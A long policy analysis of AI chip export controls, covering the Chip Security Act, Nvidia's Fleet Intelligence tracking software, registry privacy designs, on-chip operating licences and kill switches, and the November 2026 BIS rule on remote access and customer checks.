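Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out detailed terms in June, when he offered the act as an addition to the House defence bill. The final version may differ. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered AI chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The requirement covers chips for AI data centres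 and leaves out ordinary processors. Companies could use any of these methods that the Secretary accepts:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- "ping-based location verification", which is the delay check, through secure software or firmware;
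- any other mechanism that gives the Secretary significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

So the act would not necessarily put a tracker in every chip. A large American cloud company could perhaps comply through paperwork if it kept secure control of its chips, including their repair and disposal. A foreign competitor could use the same method only if the Secretary judged it reliable.

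Lawmakers have weakened the bill over time. Rehman points out that the original gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require the mechanisms, while the March version gave it a year. The March version also required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location they can't confirm. Huizenga's June text says only that the rule "may include" such a duty. A Reuters report from early December, carried by The Standard, says the bill would require chipmakers to notify the government of suspected diversion. Negotiators may have restored the stronger wording, or the report may summarise an earlier version.

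Other parts of the text create a greater risk of abuse. The Secretary can require mechanisms that vary "by geographical region and by party". This is reasonable because an unknown company near a smuggling route deserves more scrutiny than an established one. But the permitted grounds include foreign-policy objectives, and an official could order inspections for one company and accept a letter from its competitor. The Secretary could also waive the requirements on grounds of competitiveness and national security, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

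The Secretary may, but is not required to, keep a record of covered products, including "the location and current end-user of each such product", and may require anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the information. For exported chips, this record would be the registry that researchers have proposed.

Huizenga's text also says it shouldn't be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. That doesn't forbid the Secretary from requiring one, and the same text lets the Secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms after a later study. A court might still conclude that Congress never authorised kill switches. But the text also applies section 1762 of the 2018 export-control law, which exempts export decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

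### Whether tracking is practical

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, repeats those words with approval and adds an economic argument. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts, which they advertised as free of US restrictions. He fears that buyers of AI chips will also turn to non-American products, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier.

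The comparison is fair but incomplete. Buyers who dislike American tracking have a reason to prefer Chinese chips, especially if they think the tracking might later be used to switch their chips off. Still, buyers now accept a lot from Nvidia because its chips are better, and a check that revealed only the country a chip was in would be a very small burden for most honest customers.

The technical objection has weakened. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that CSET concluded in September 2026 that the signal method was the cheapest of the act's options. According to the same report, it is also the hardest to evade. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, but they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year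 that would require licences to operate advanced chips and make each chip check its licence before connecting.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia had already developed a location tool when its trade association objected. In December 2025, Nvidia announced software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that customers could install to monitor their chips. It estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers and from telemetry (data the machines report about themselves). HWSW's *Nehezíti az Nvidia a chipcsempészek dolgát* reported that the tool would be optional and open source, so that outsiders could check its security. Nvidia said the software could only read data, not control the chips remotely or shut them down.

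The tool became generally available in May 2026. It works with Nvidia's last three generations of data-centre chips, and on the newest two it uses cryptography to confirm that the components are authentic, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). That check detects swapped labels and dummy servers if the software is running.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to testify to a House committee, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*, the tool is meant to let customers prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia will also keep inspecting sites in person after delivery.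 The company has not said what happens to a neocloud that refuses or when the requirement will start, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a sizable trial but a small part of the market. US officials approved about nine times as many Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. TradingCenter points out that Nvidia has not said how many chips fall under the new requirement, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of them the tool covers. The customers who have installed the software so far presumably had little to hide. Their experience shows that tracking works at scale when owners cooperate, but the industry has not yet shown how well it works against people trying to defeat it.

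Nvidia's promise about shutting chips down is also narrower than a customer might want. Outsiders can read the code that runs on customers' machines, but that code sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia operates, and they can't see what Nvidia does there. Customers can use the tool to see how heavily they are using their chips, so Nvidia presumably receives that information too. Nvidia could punish a neocloud without a kill switch, by denying it the next generation of chips. In less than a year, Nvidia turned an optional tool into a condition imposed on a whole class of customers, though no law required it to.

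### What the holder of the record could do

A full registry would show who had how much computing power, and a reader could work out from this what each owner was able to build. Take a company with 20,000 H100 chips. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in practice. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the company could therefore perform

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

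That is several times what GPT-4 took to train. The company's competitors would pay for this estimate, and they might pay more for the dates of new registry entries, which would reveal a large project months before any announcement.

A government could use a chip registry to choose targets for powers it already has. The registry itself can't stop a chip from working, but officials could use it to refuse an owner's next export licence, press a cloud company to close an account, or ask a friendly government to seize the machines at a particular address. They might also use it for a purpose nobody mentioned when it was created, as US officials did with census records during the Second World War.

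Because the American act covers exported chips, its registry would give the US government information about computing power held abroad. US officials could know the size and location of an ally's national AI data centres, while the ally would have no comparable information about American ones. Like an export licence, the registry would not cover a domestic critic of the president who rented computing in the United States. That protects domestic critics, but Congress could later extend the registry to domestic chips using the existing software and procedures.

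Leaks are more likely than a deliberate campaign, because they need only one careless or corrupt person. Somebody will ask for the data, as Nvidia's top lawyer apparently did during the Megaspeed investigation. A foreign intelligence service would try harder to get it, and would do so secretly.

Nvidia could misuse its records without leaking them. If a neocloud's Nvidia chips sat idle for weeks, Nvidia might guess that the neocloud was short of money or had moved work to a rival's chips, and either would be useful to know before negotiating the next contract.

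### Registries that store less

Catching smugglers takes much less information than a record of every chip's end-user. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the act, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to, which doesn't require identifying end-users. Huizenga's text requires the Secretary to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when designing the later, enhanced mechanisms, but doesn't specify how. Officials could adapt several methods from ordinary database security to chips.

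**Hashed records.** A hash is a string of characters that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into it. The registry could store a hash of the chip's identity, owner and site, combined with a long random number that only the owner keeps. During an inspection, the owner reveals the details and the number, and the inspector recomputes the hash to check that it matches the record. A thief who copied the database would get only meaningless strings. Without the random number, the thief could recover the details by trying every combination. With 10 million chips and 1,000 plausible owners, there are only 10 billion combinations, and a single modern graphics card could try them all in seconds.

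The disadvantage is that officials can't add up anyone's holdings either, so they would not notice one company quietly collecting 100,000 chips. A regulator worried about dangerous AI would want to know that. The rules would also need a penalty for owners who claimed to have lost the random number.

With **country-level answers**, the body that runs the timing servers tells the government only "in Malaysia" or "not confirmed", and deletes the measurements. This suits export control, where the law mostly depends on which country the chip is in. It works poorly near borders, and the owner has to trust the body to delete the data. Anyone who kept the chip's internet address might also be able to use it to find the site.

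Custody of a chip registry could be split between two bodies so that neither can browse the full record alone. One would hold a list matching chips to code numbers, and the other a list matching code numbers to owners. If a chip failed its location check, the first body would send that chip's code to the second and get the owner's name back. The protection disappears if both bodies report to the same minister, who can order them to merge the lists. For exported chips, the second body could be in the buyer's country, but then a government that tolerated smuggling could refuse to give names.

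**Logged queries.** The last method leaves the record intact but permanently logs who looked up what, and why. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later deletion breaks the chain, and an outside auditor keeps copies. This would deter an employee who wanted to sell a competitor's details, and it would give a court a log to examine. But it can only reveal misuse after the fact, and it offers little protection in a country where the auditor fears the government.

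Of these safeguards, hashing protects best against hackers, and logs probably protect best against dishonest staff. A government determined to target a particular company is much harder to stop, because it can order the company to reveal its random number or send inspectors. Even so, it would have to do this openly and one company at a time, whereas a full registry would let it search everyone in secret.

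Hashed records and country-level answers would probably be enough for the act's stated purpose, but people who want a registry for other purposes will find them too weak. Rehman, for instance, wants the Commerce Department's record to be compulsory so that governments can use it to verify a future AI treaty. If that treaty limited each country's computing power, verifying it would require totals that these designs are meant to hide.

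## Operating licences and off-switches built into chips

An operating licence is a signed, temporary permission for a chip to run. A chip designed to need one stops or slows down when the licence expires, whereas a registry can only help officials find the chip. Engineers have published several designs for such licences, though no government is known to require any of them for AI chips. A licence issuer would have more direct power than an export official, because refusing a licence would disable machines the customer had already bought and installed.

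### How a chip checks its licence

The check uses a pair of matched numbers, as a registry's identity test does, but here the issuer keeps the secret number, called the signing key. The factory stores the other number, the public key, in the chip. An owner who reads the public key out of a chip can't use it to forge a licence.

A typical exchange would go like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the issuer along with the chip's identity.
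2. If the issuer agrees, it writes a licence containing the chip's identity, the random number, an allowance of use and perhaps an expiry date. It signs the licence and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature against its public key and confirms that the identity and random number match its own.
4. The chip adds the allowance to an internal counter, which falls as the chip works.
5. When the counter reaches zero or the date passes, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence.

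The identity stops an owner from using one chip's licence on another, and the random number stops him from loading the same licence twice. The allowance can be in hours or in operations. For an H100, at the same 40 per cent efficiency as before, a month's work comes to

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²¹ operations

None of this requires the chip to be online. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a licence that the owner could load from a memory stick and the chip would check locally. Researchers therefore call the method offline licensing. Keeping the chip off the internet defeats a location check, but it doesn't get around this kind of licence.

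Expiry dates are harder to enforce than allowances of operations, because the chip needs a clock that its owner can't turn back. An allowance needs no clock, but a smuggler can save up unused operations on idle chips. After a power cut, the chip must either remember how much of the allowance is left or reset it to zero; otherwise the owner could refill it by switching the chip off and on.

A chip's designers can choose what happens when its licence lapses. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a cluster of 20,000 chips would do the work of 200. The scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

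### Why a chip can stop without a command

If a chip's off-switch waits for a command, the owner can block the command by unplugging the network cable. With an expiring licence, the chip stops unless a renewal message arrives, so unplugging the cable eventually shuts it down. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

This makes the control hard to evade and easy to abuse. An official could close a laboratory by leaving its renewal request unanswered, which from outside would look the same as a backlog. There would be no order for a judge to overturn or a newspaper to print. Nvidia's wait for its promised H20 export licences only held up sales, but a similar delay in renewing operating licences could shut down a working data centre.

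Chips would also stop working, without anyone intending it, if the licence issuer went bankrupt, lost its signing key in a fire, or closed during a budget dispute. A country at war might lose contact with a foreign issuer when it most needed its computers.

Longer licences reduce these dangers but weaken the control. If an issuer granted 90-day licences for a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips and discovered a dangerous project the next morning, the project could still perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations before the licences expired. With weekly licences it could perform only about 5 × 10²⁴, but the owner would have only a week to persuade a court to intervene, and few courts work that fast.

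### Petrie's off-switch and the FlexHEG processor

The hardware has to resist an owner who has physical access to the chip and wants to remove the lock. James Petrie, an AI hardware researcher, has worked on two ways to do this.

Ansari describes his embedded off-switch as thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential logic and has its own allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, that logic stops and causes faults that make the chip useless. An attacker gains little by defeating one block, because the others still need licences.

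Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, including a circuit for checking signatures and a random-number generator of about 70 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. The public key is stored in MaskROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes in the chip's physical pattern. The main weakness is that the blocks are spread across the chip's surface with no protective case around them.

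Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) concentrate security in a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through this processor. It can count operations, record which data a developer used for training, block work that breaks a rule and require an operating licence. If sensors detect a break-in, the processor erases its secrets or blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

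FlexHEG can do much more than Petrie's blocks. It could let a developer prove to an inspector how much computing a training run had used, without giving anybody an off-switch. Its designers also want to be able to change the rules after the chips are sold, hence "flexible". However, an attacker would have only one security processor to defeat, and nobody has published figures on how much passing all the chip's traffic through that processor would slow the chip.

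Ansari's April 2026 survey puts both designs in the category "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It repeats an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres to matter. FlexHEG's designers say they are confident that some version is feasible, but that early versions may have to compromise on security.

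Licence checks based on the security features of existing chips could come sooner, and Ansari rates them "near-term". They would be weaker against an owner with physical access, especially a state. Researchers have published a series of attacks on one such feature, Intel's SGX, which was supposed to protect a program even from the computer's owner. All these ratings are one author's judgements, based on other people's papers and not on hardware tests.

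Ansari also suggests a lower standard of security, under which a chip might only need to show when someone has tampered with it, like the seals that inspectors rely on at nuclear sites. This would suit a treaty with regular inspections but would do little about smuggled chips that inspectors never see.

### Who can refuse, and who can rewrite the rules

Each licence is for one device, so whoever holds the signing key can refuse to renew one owner's licences while renewing everyone else's. With a chip registry, the issuer would also know which devices to refuse. The issuer could apply milder pressure by renewing a critic's licences weekly and a friend's yearly. It could also charge for renewals, and buyers of second-hand chips would depend on the issuer too. A chip with one public key accepts licences from only one issuer, so its owner can't switch issuers the way a cloud customer can try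 another provider. Proposals to limit this power include dividing the signing key among several holders and making licences that can't single out a user.

The licensing mechanism works the same way whoever makes the decision. Chandra and colleagues propose licences for AI agents that the people affected would approve or refuse by contributing tokens for or against. Their formula adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so that the number of supporters counts for more than their wealth. Five people who each give 4 tokens produce a score of (5 × √4)² = 100, and beat an opponent who gives 36 tokens and scores 36. They exclude catastrophic or irreversible harms because they think such a market is unsuitable for them. The scheme would still depend on whoever holds the signing key to honour the vote.

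The key used to sign a chip's firmware, the basic software that operates its hardware, may matter more than the key used to sign licences. An Nvidia H100 checks for Nvidia's signature on its firmware when it starts up. This stops criminals from installing their own version, but it also means that Nvidia decides what firmware the chip will run. If the licence check is part of the firmware, Nvidia could replace the licence issuer's public key, add a condition about location or remove the licence requirement for a favoured customer.

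Nvidia might even be able to add a licence check to chips it has already sold. Such controls don't always need new hardware, since changes to firmware or drivers may be enough (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

Even if a law made the Commerce Department the only issuer of operating licences, Nvidia would still sign the chips' firmware, so it could enable chips the department hadn't licensed or disable chips it had. Doing so on its own initiative would probably be illegal. But a president with influence over Nvidia could ask it for a firmware update and bypass the department's procedures.

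An owner could decline the update, but only for a while, because the same package usually contains security fixes and Nvidia could make new software or technical support depend on it. Petrie's design offers better protection, because no update can change a key fixed in the chip's circuits at the factory. Nvidia then couldn't grant permission in the issuer's place, but it could still stop the chip, since a bad firmware update can disable almost any device.

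Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to want such controls. O'Gara and colleagues think chip companies might welcome a way to restrict products to their intended uses. They give the example of customers who buy Nvidia's gaming chips in bulk and connect them to train AI, which breaks Nvidia's terms of service. Customers have less reason to welcome such restrictions, which would help Nvidia charge AI buyers more for similar hardware.

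### Smart meters that a company can switch off

In 2010 energy companies were preparing to install hundreds of millions of smart electricity meters with remote off-switches, which were meant mainly for moving customers who fell behind on their bills to prepayment. The Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Fuloria warned in *Who controls the off switch?* that these switches were a new strategic weakness.

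In one published scenario, an attacker takes over the central system that controls electricity meters and orders every meter to cut the supply. The attacker then orders the meters to replace their cryptographic keys with ones the electricity companies don't have, so the companies can't undo the first command. Electricians have to bypass the meters house by house, and some people die of cold or because their medical equipment fails. The attacker could be a hostile state, a criminal gang demanding a ransom, or a former employee with a grudge.

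Losing a data centre would usually be less deadly than a national blackout in winter, but it could be harder to recover from in one respect. An electrician can bypass an electricity meter with a cable, whereas the designers of a chip's off-switch try to make bypassing it impossible.

Anderson and Fuloria also saw a political danger. The British government planned to send all messages to meters through its own central system, which would let it impose power cuts on individual households, including, they noted, families who missed an energy-saving target. They did not think this was an immediate threat, but thought the possibility would make many people uneasy.

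They proposed several remedies:

- A **notice period** of, say, 14 days before a meter moves to prepayment, so that an attack becomes obvious before it takes effect.
- A **reserve** of about 20 kilowatt-hours, which a customer with an empty prepayment meter can release by pressing a button.
- A **daily limit**, enforced by the regulator's equipment, of a few thousand customer accounts that one company can take over from another.
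- **Shared control**, under which a takeover needs two companies, or a company and the regulator.
- A **backup key**, perhaps in a bank vault, which the regulator can obtain only by applying to a court.

Some of these would transfer easily to AI chips. A chip whose licence lapsed could keep running at half speed. This would be more useful than RAND's 1 per cent and might keep a hospital's service going during a legal dispute over the licence. A backup key would help if someone stole the first one, but with Petrie's design the factory would have to include it from the start.

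Notice periods and daily limits are harder to apply to expiring licences, because they work by slowing down commands, and an expiring licence shuts a chip down without one. To get the same protection, the chip would have to keep running until it received a signed order to stop, and the owner could block that order by disconnecting the chip. It is therefore hard to protect owners from an issuer that fails to renew licences while also preventing owners from evading a shutdown.

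Anderson and Fuloria made the same point about the manufacturer's key. Meter makers needed a key in every meter anyway, to authenticate software upgrades, so it was tempting to make that key the root of the whole system. Anderson and Fuloria asked what would happen if hackers stole it, and whether the makers would accept liability along with the power. They also asked how a vault would protect the key from an attacker who got a job at the company. They offered no complete answer and said that nobody had agreed on one.

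### Wiretaps that outsiders took over

Attackers have already used official access systems against the people who owned them. Vodafone's telephone exchanges in Greece, which Ericsson supplied, contained functions for lawful wiretapping, but Vodafone hadn't bought the separate program for ordering and logging taps. In 2004 intruders installed hidden software in the exchanges that used these functions to copy calls from about a hundred mobile phones, including that of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis. The tapping ended in March 2005, after engineers investigating undelivered text messages found the software. The intruders' job was much easier because the wiretapping functions were already in the exchanges.

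In a more recent American case, Chinese hackers broke into US telephone networks. Ball (2025) says in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that they got in at least partly through the wiretapping access that US companies must by law provide to the police.

These cases resemble some chip controls more than others. Wiretapping equipment copies what people say, whereas a simple licence check only verifies a signature and counts operations. A thief with the licence key could defeat the control by issuing licences to everyone, but he couldn't use the key to read anyone's data. To stop somebody else's chips, he would have to block their renewals or interfere with their firmware. A FlexHEG processor is much more like a telephone exchange, because all of the AI chip's traffic passes through it.

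### The dispute over back doors

Ball argues against more intrusive on-chip controls that would examine a chip's calculations for signs that someone was misusing an AI model. He acknowledges that these controls could monitor how people use published models, which the developers can't do themselves. But he says the controls would at the very least be a "government-mandated security vulnerability", and at worst would let the government watch all AI computing done on the chips. He also expects them to push users towards an underground market and give hostile countries another reason to make their own chips.

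This argument's point about vulnerability still applies to a licence check that has no access to a chip's calculations, although its point about surveillance doesn't. A government would still be requiring every chip owner to depend on a key that someone might steal or misuse.

Nvidia took a similar position in August 2025, when its chief security officer wrote on the company's blog that kill switches and back doors would be "a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying this, since foreign customers don't want a product that Washington can turn off. Its record on technical claims is also poor. Former congressional staff say the company told them in 2025 that locating chips would take entirely new technology. That December, it announced software that locates them. But the objection to kill switches is about what happens if they work, and it's a good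 one regardless of Nvidia's motives or record.

Off-switches could cost chipmakers foreign sales. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained back doors, and pointed to calls from American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that there were any back doors. The regulator published no evidence of one, but its suspicion gave China a public reason to discourage purchases. If US law required an off-switch, foreign governments would know that the chips had one.

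There is no comparable record of abuse for AI chips. In the opinion column *'Kill switch'*, Sharma (2026) finds no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has admitted to remotely disabling customers' chips over export controls. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the means to do so at scale don't exist yet and a company might not admit to it.

Proponents such as O'Gara and colleagues reply that the alternative may be a broader ban. The US government may restrict chip sales to a third country if it worries that the chips will end up in China. Reliable location checks and a way to deactivate smuggled chips could let those sales continue. O'Gara and colleagues also think licences could help rival countries trust each other to keep a safety agreement. They want strong privacy protections, and admit that governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before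 relaxing any existing control.

In *Part III*, the last of three reports on FlexHEG, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that publishing a design's plans won't be enough to convince other countries that it has no hidden back doors, because people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another. If that fails, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, with both fitted to every chip, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

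They would also have inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 100 altered devices, it would be under 10 per cent. They would therefore distribute devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur couldn't direct the altered ones to a chosen victim.

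These measures make secret access much harder, but they offer less protection against deliberate shutdowns. When two processors must agree, either bloc could stop a chip by making its own processor give the wrong answer. Aarne and Petrie see a related danger in letting one bloc build the guarantee processor for another's chips, because flaws in the licence mechanism might let the builder restrict those chips. When the controller openly holds a licence key, inspectors have no back door to find. They could confirm that the design worked exactly as published, and the controller could still stop the chip.

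Some of the evidence supporters cite concerns a different control. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, points out that working prototypes of location checks already run on H100 chips. This is good evidence against the claim that tracking is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a tamper-resistant off-switch.

### Foster's planned licence bill

Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting up if they weren't licensed under export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* noted that blocking startup would be much harder technically than tracking, and quoted Foster as saying he could discuss the details with chip suppliers. The bill that he and seven colleagues introduced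 that May required location checks, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Its later versions don't require an off-switch.

Foster plans to try again with the stricter bill that Infobae describes, which would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli report from November 2026, says he intends to introduce the bill early in 2027 and that a chip would not run at all without an active licence.

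Neither report says who would sign the licences or whether they would expire. A permanent licence that a chip checked once at start-up would give the issuer one chance to refuse, while a licence renewed monthly would give it twelve a year. It also isn't clear whether chips in American data centres would need licences. Foster's 2025 plan concerned export controls, which would not affect a university in Ohio, but a requirement for all advanced chips would.

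The deadline would also matter, because new hardware of the kind Petrie describes would take years to design and years more to replace the chips now in use. If Congress wanted results sooner, Nvidia would probably have to add the check through firmware, which is signed with a key that Nvidia holds.

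## Identity checks on cloud customers

A cloud provider can already stop a customer's work by closing its account, while an off-switch inside the chip would take years to develop. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks help the provider decide which accounts to close by requiring it to find out who each customer is and who owns it. Banks have done these checks for decades. In November 2026 the US government made them a condition for companies buying AI chips to rent out abroad.

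### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows the name and address a customer gives, the card or bank account she pays with and the internet addresses she logs in from. Its billing system records how many chips she rents and for how long, which is enough to estimate the size of a training run. For example, 1,000 H100 chips running for 30 days at 40 per cent efficiency perform about 10²⁴ operations. Network equipment also measures how much data moves in and out and between the chips, which helps to distinguish training from inference.

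A cloud provider normally doesn't see what its customers are computing. Customers encrypt their data on its way to the data centre and on the disks there. But an ordinary chip has to decrypt data before working on it, and the provider usually controls the software that divides its machines among customers, so it could often copy the contents of memory. Contracts, privacy laws and the fear of losing business discourage this. Confidential computing, a feature of the H100 and later chips, gives firmer protection by keeping data encrypted everywhere outside a sealed part of the processor. The provider can then tell that 1,000 chips are busy, but not whether they are training a chatbot or modelling proteins.

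A provider that only rents out chips can check who a customer is much more easily than what she is doing. Her activity is easier to check if the provider also supplies the AI model, because her questions then pass through the provider's own software.

### How a check works

Suppose a robotics start-up asks to rent 1,000 chips from a cloud provider. The provider first compares the order with a threshold, because investigating everyone who rents one chip for an afternoon would be too expensive. A start-up that wants to avoid investigation can order 200 chips from each of five providers and stay below the threshold at all of them. Only someone with all five customer lists would notice, so a government that wants to stop this has to collect the lists.

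Next the provider identifies the customer. It asks for registration papers and the names of the directors, then compares them with the official company register and the account that pays the bill.

Tracing the owners is harder. If a Luxembourg fund holds 40 per cent of the start-up and an investor in Shanghai holds 70 per cent of the fund, her indirect share is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 per cent. She counts as an owner under a rule with a 25 per cent threshold, but not under one with a 50 per cent threshold. Shares can also understate a person's power. Someone with 51 per cent of a holding company that has 51 per cent of a start-up indirectly owns only 26 per cent of the start-up, but can choose its directors. Rules therefore usually cover control as well as ownership, though lawyers may reasonably disagree about who controls a company.

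The provider then records what it found. It may keep the record until an official asks for it, or report it to the government immediately, which gives officials a searchable list of customers. Finally, it accepts the order, applies for official permission or refuses. It may have to refuse a customer it can't identify, so someone who lacks a document can be shut out just like someone whose documents raise a problem.

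### The 2023 proposal and the 2024 draft

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such a scheme for AI in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government and cloud companies to set a high threshold of computing power and keep adjusting it, so that the checks would apply only to customers able to build frontier models. Providers would keep records on those customers and report any that raised concerns. Officials could then act against particular buyers without banning chip sales to whole countries.

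The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 was much broader. US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including people on free trials, and identify anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of a customer or had substantial control over it. Providers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have barred or restricted accounts held by particular foreigners, or by customers in particular countries.

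The Commerce Department took comments on its proposed rule until April 2024 and has apparently never issued a final version. The rule's reporting duty for AI training came from the October 2023 executive order, which Trump's administration revoked. Officials could probably revive the identity checks without a new law, because those came from an older order that Trump signed in January 2021.

### The November 2026 rule

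Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could still rent them. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reported that China Telecom used a data centre containing Nvidia B300 chips. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Trump administration resisted further rules until Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO over a scandal about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

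The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026. An interim final rule is binding while the agency is still taking comments. This one took effect when BIS published it on 19 November, a date that BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms.

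Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to restricted companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which quotes the text, explains that aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips in a group. Sites that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting chips between buildings. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States.

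A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, though National Law Review counts 22. The location of the office that rents the chips doesn't matter. BIS had already taken that view of direct chip sales, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. The rule also covers indirect use, such as a German company training models for a Chinese one or supplying models to it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

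The KYC duty comes from how BIS defines knowledge. A supplier that wants to show it didn't know of a restricted use must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether any customer is "subject to direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies in restricted countries. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knew about the use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

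Data-centre operators are liable too. If an operator later starts serving restricted companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission, even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that foreign data centres run by American companies get no exception. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS reviews applications case by case. Comments close on 18 or 19 January; law firms give different dates.

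The main exemption covers systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as a shop's recommendations. A system that generates anything new doesn't qualify, and the supplier must report the arrangement. Katten advises clients to confirm that the exemption is available at all, because the rule's preamble states that operators serving recommendation systems need a licence after 90 days.

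A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. In the first five countries, recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, additional end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. BIS will therefore have much of the information a chip registry would hold on those shipments, whether or not the Chip Security Act passes.

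BIS may lack the legal authority for some of this. WilmerHale says BIS used to advise companies that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it the authority, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. Yet BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule always applied where a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing. It invites companies that broke that rule to report themselves, even though its earlier advice had seemed to permit what they did.

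### How small 12 million is

An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 989 × 16, or 15,800. A data centre therefore exceeds the limit when restricted companies have access to 758 of them. In 90 days, at 40 per cent efficiency, those chips could perform

758 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

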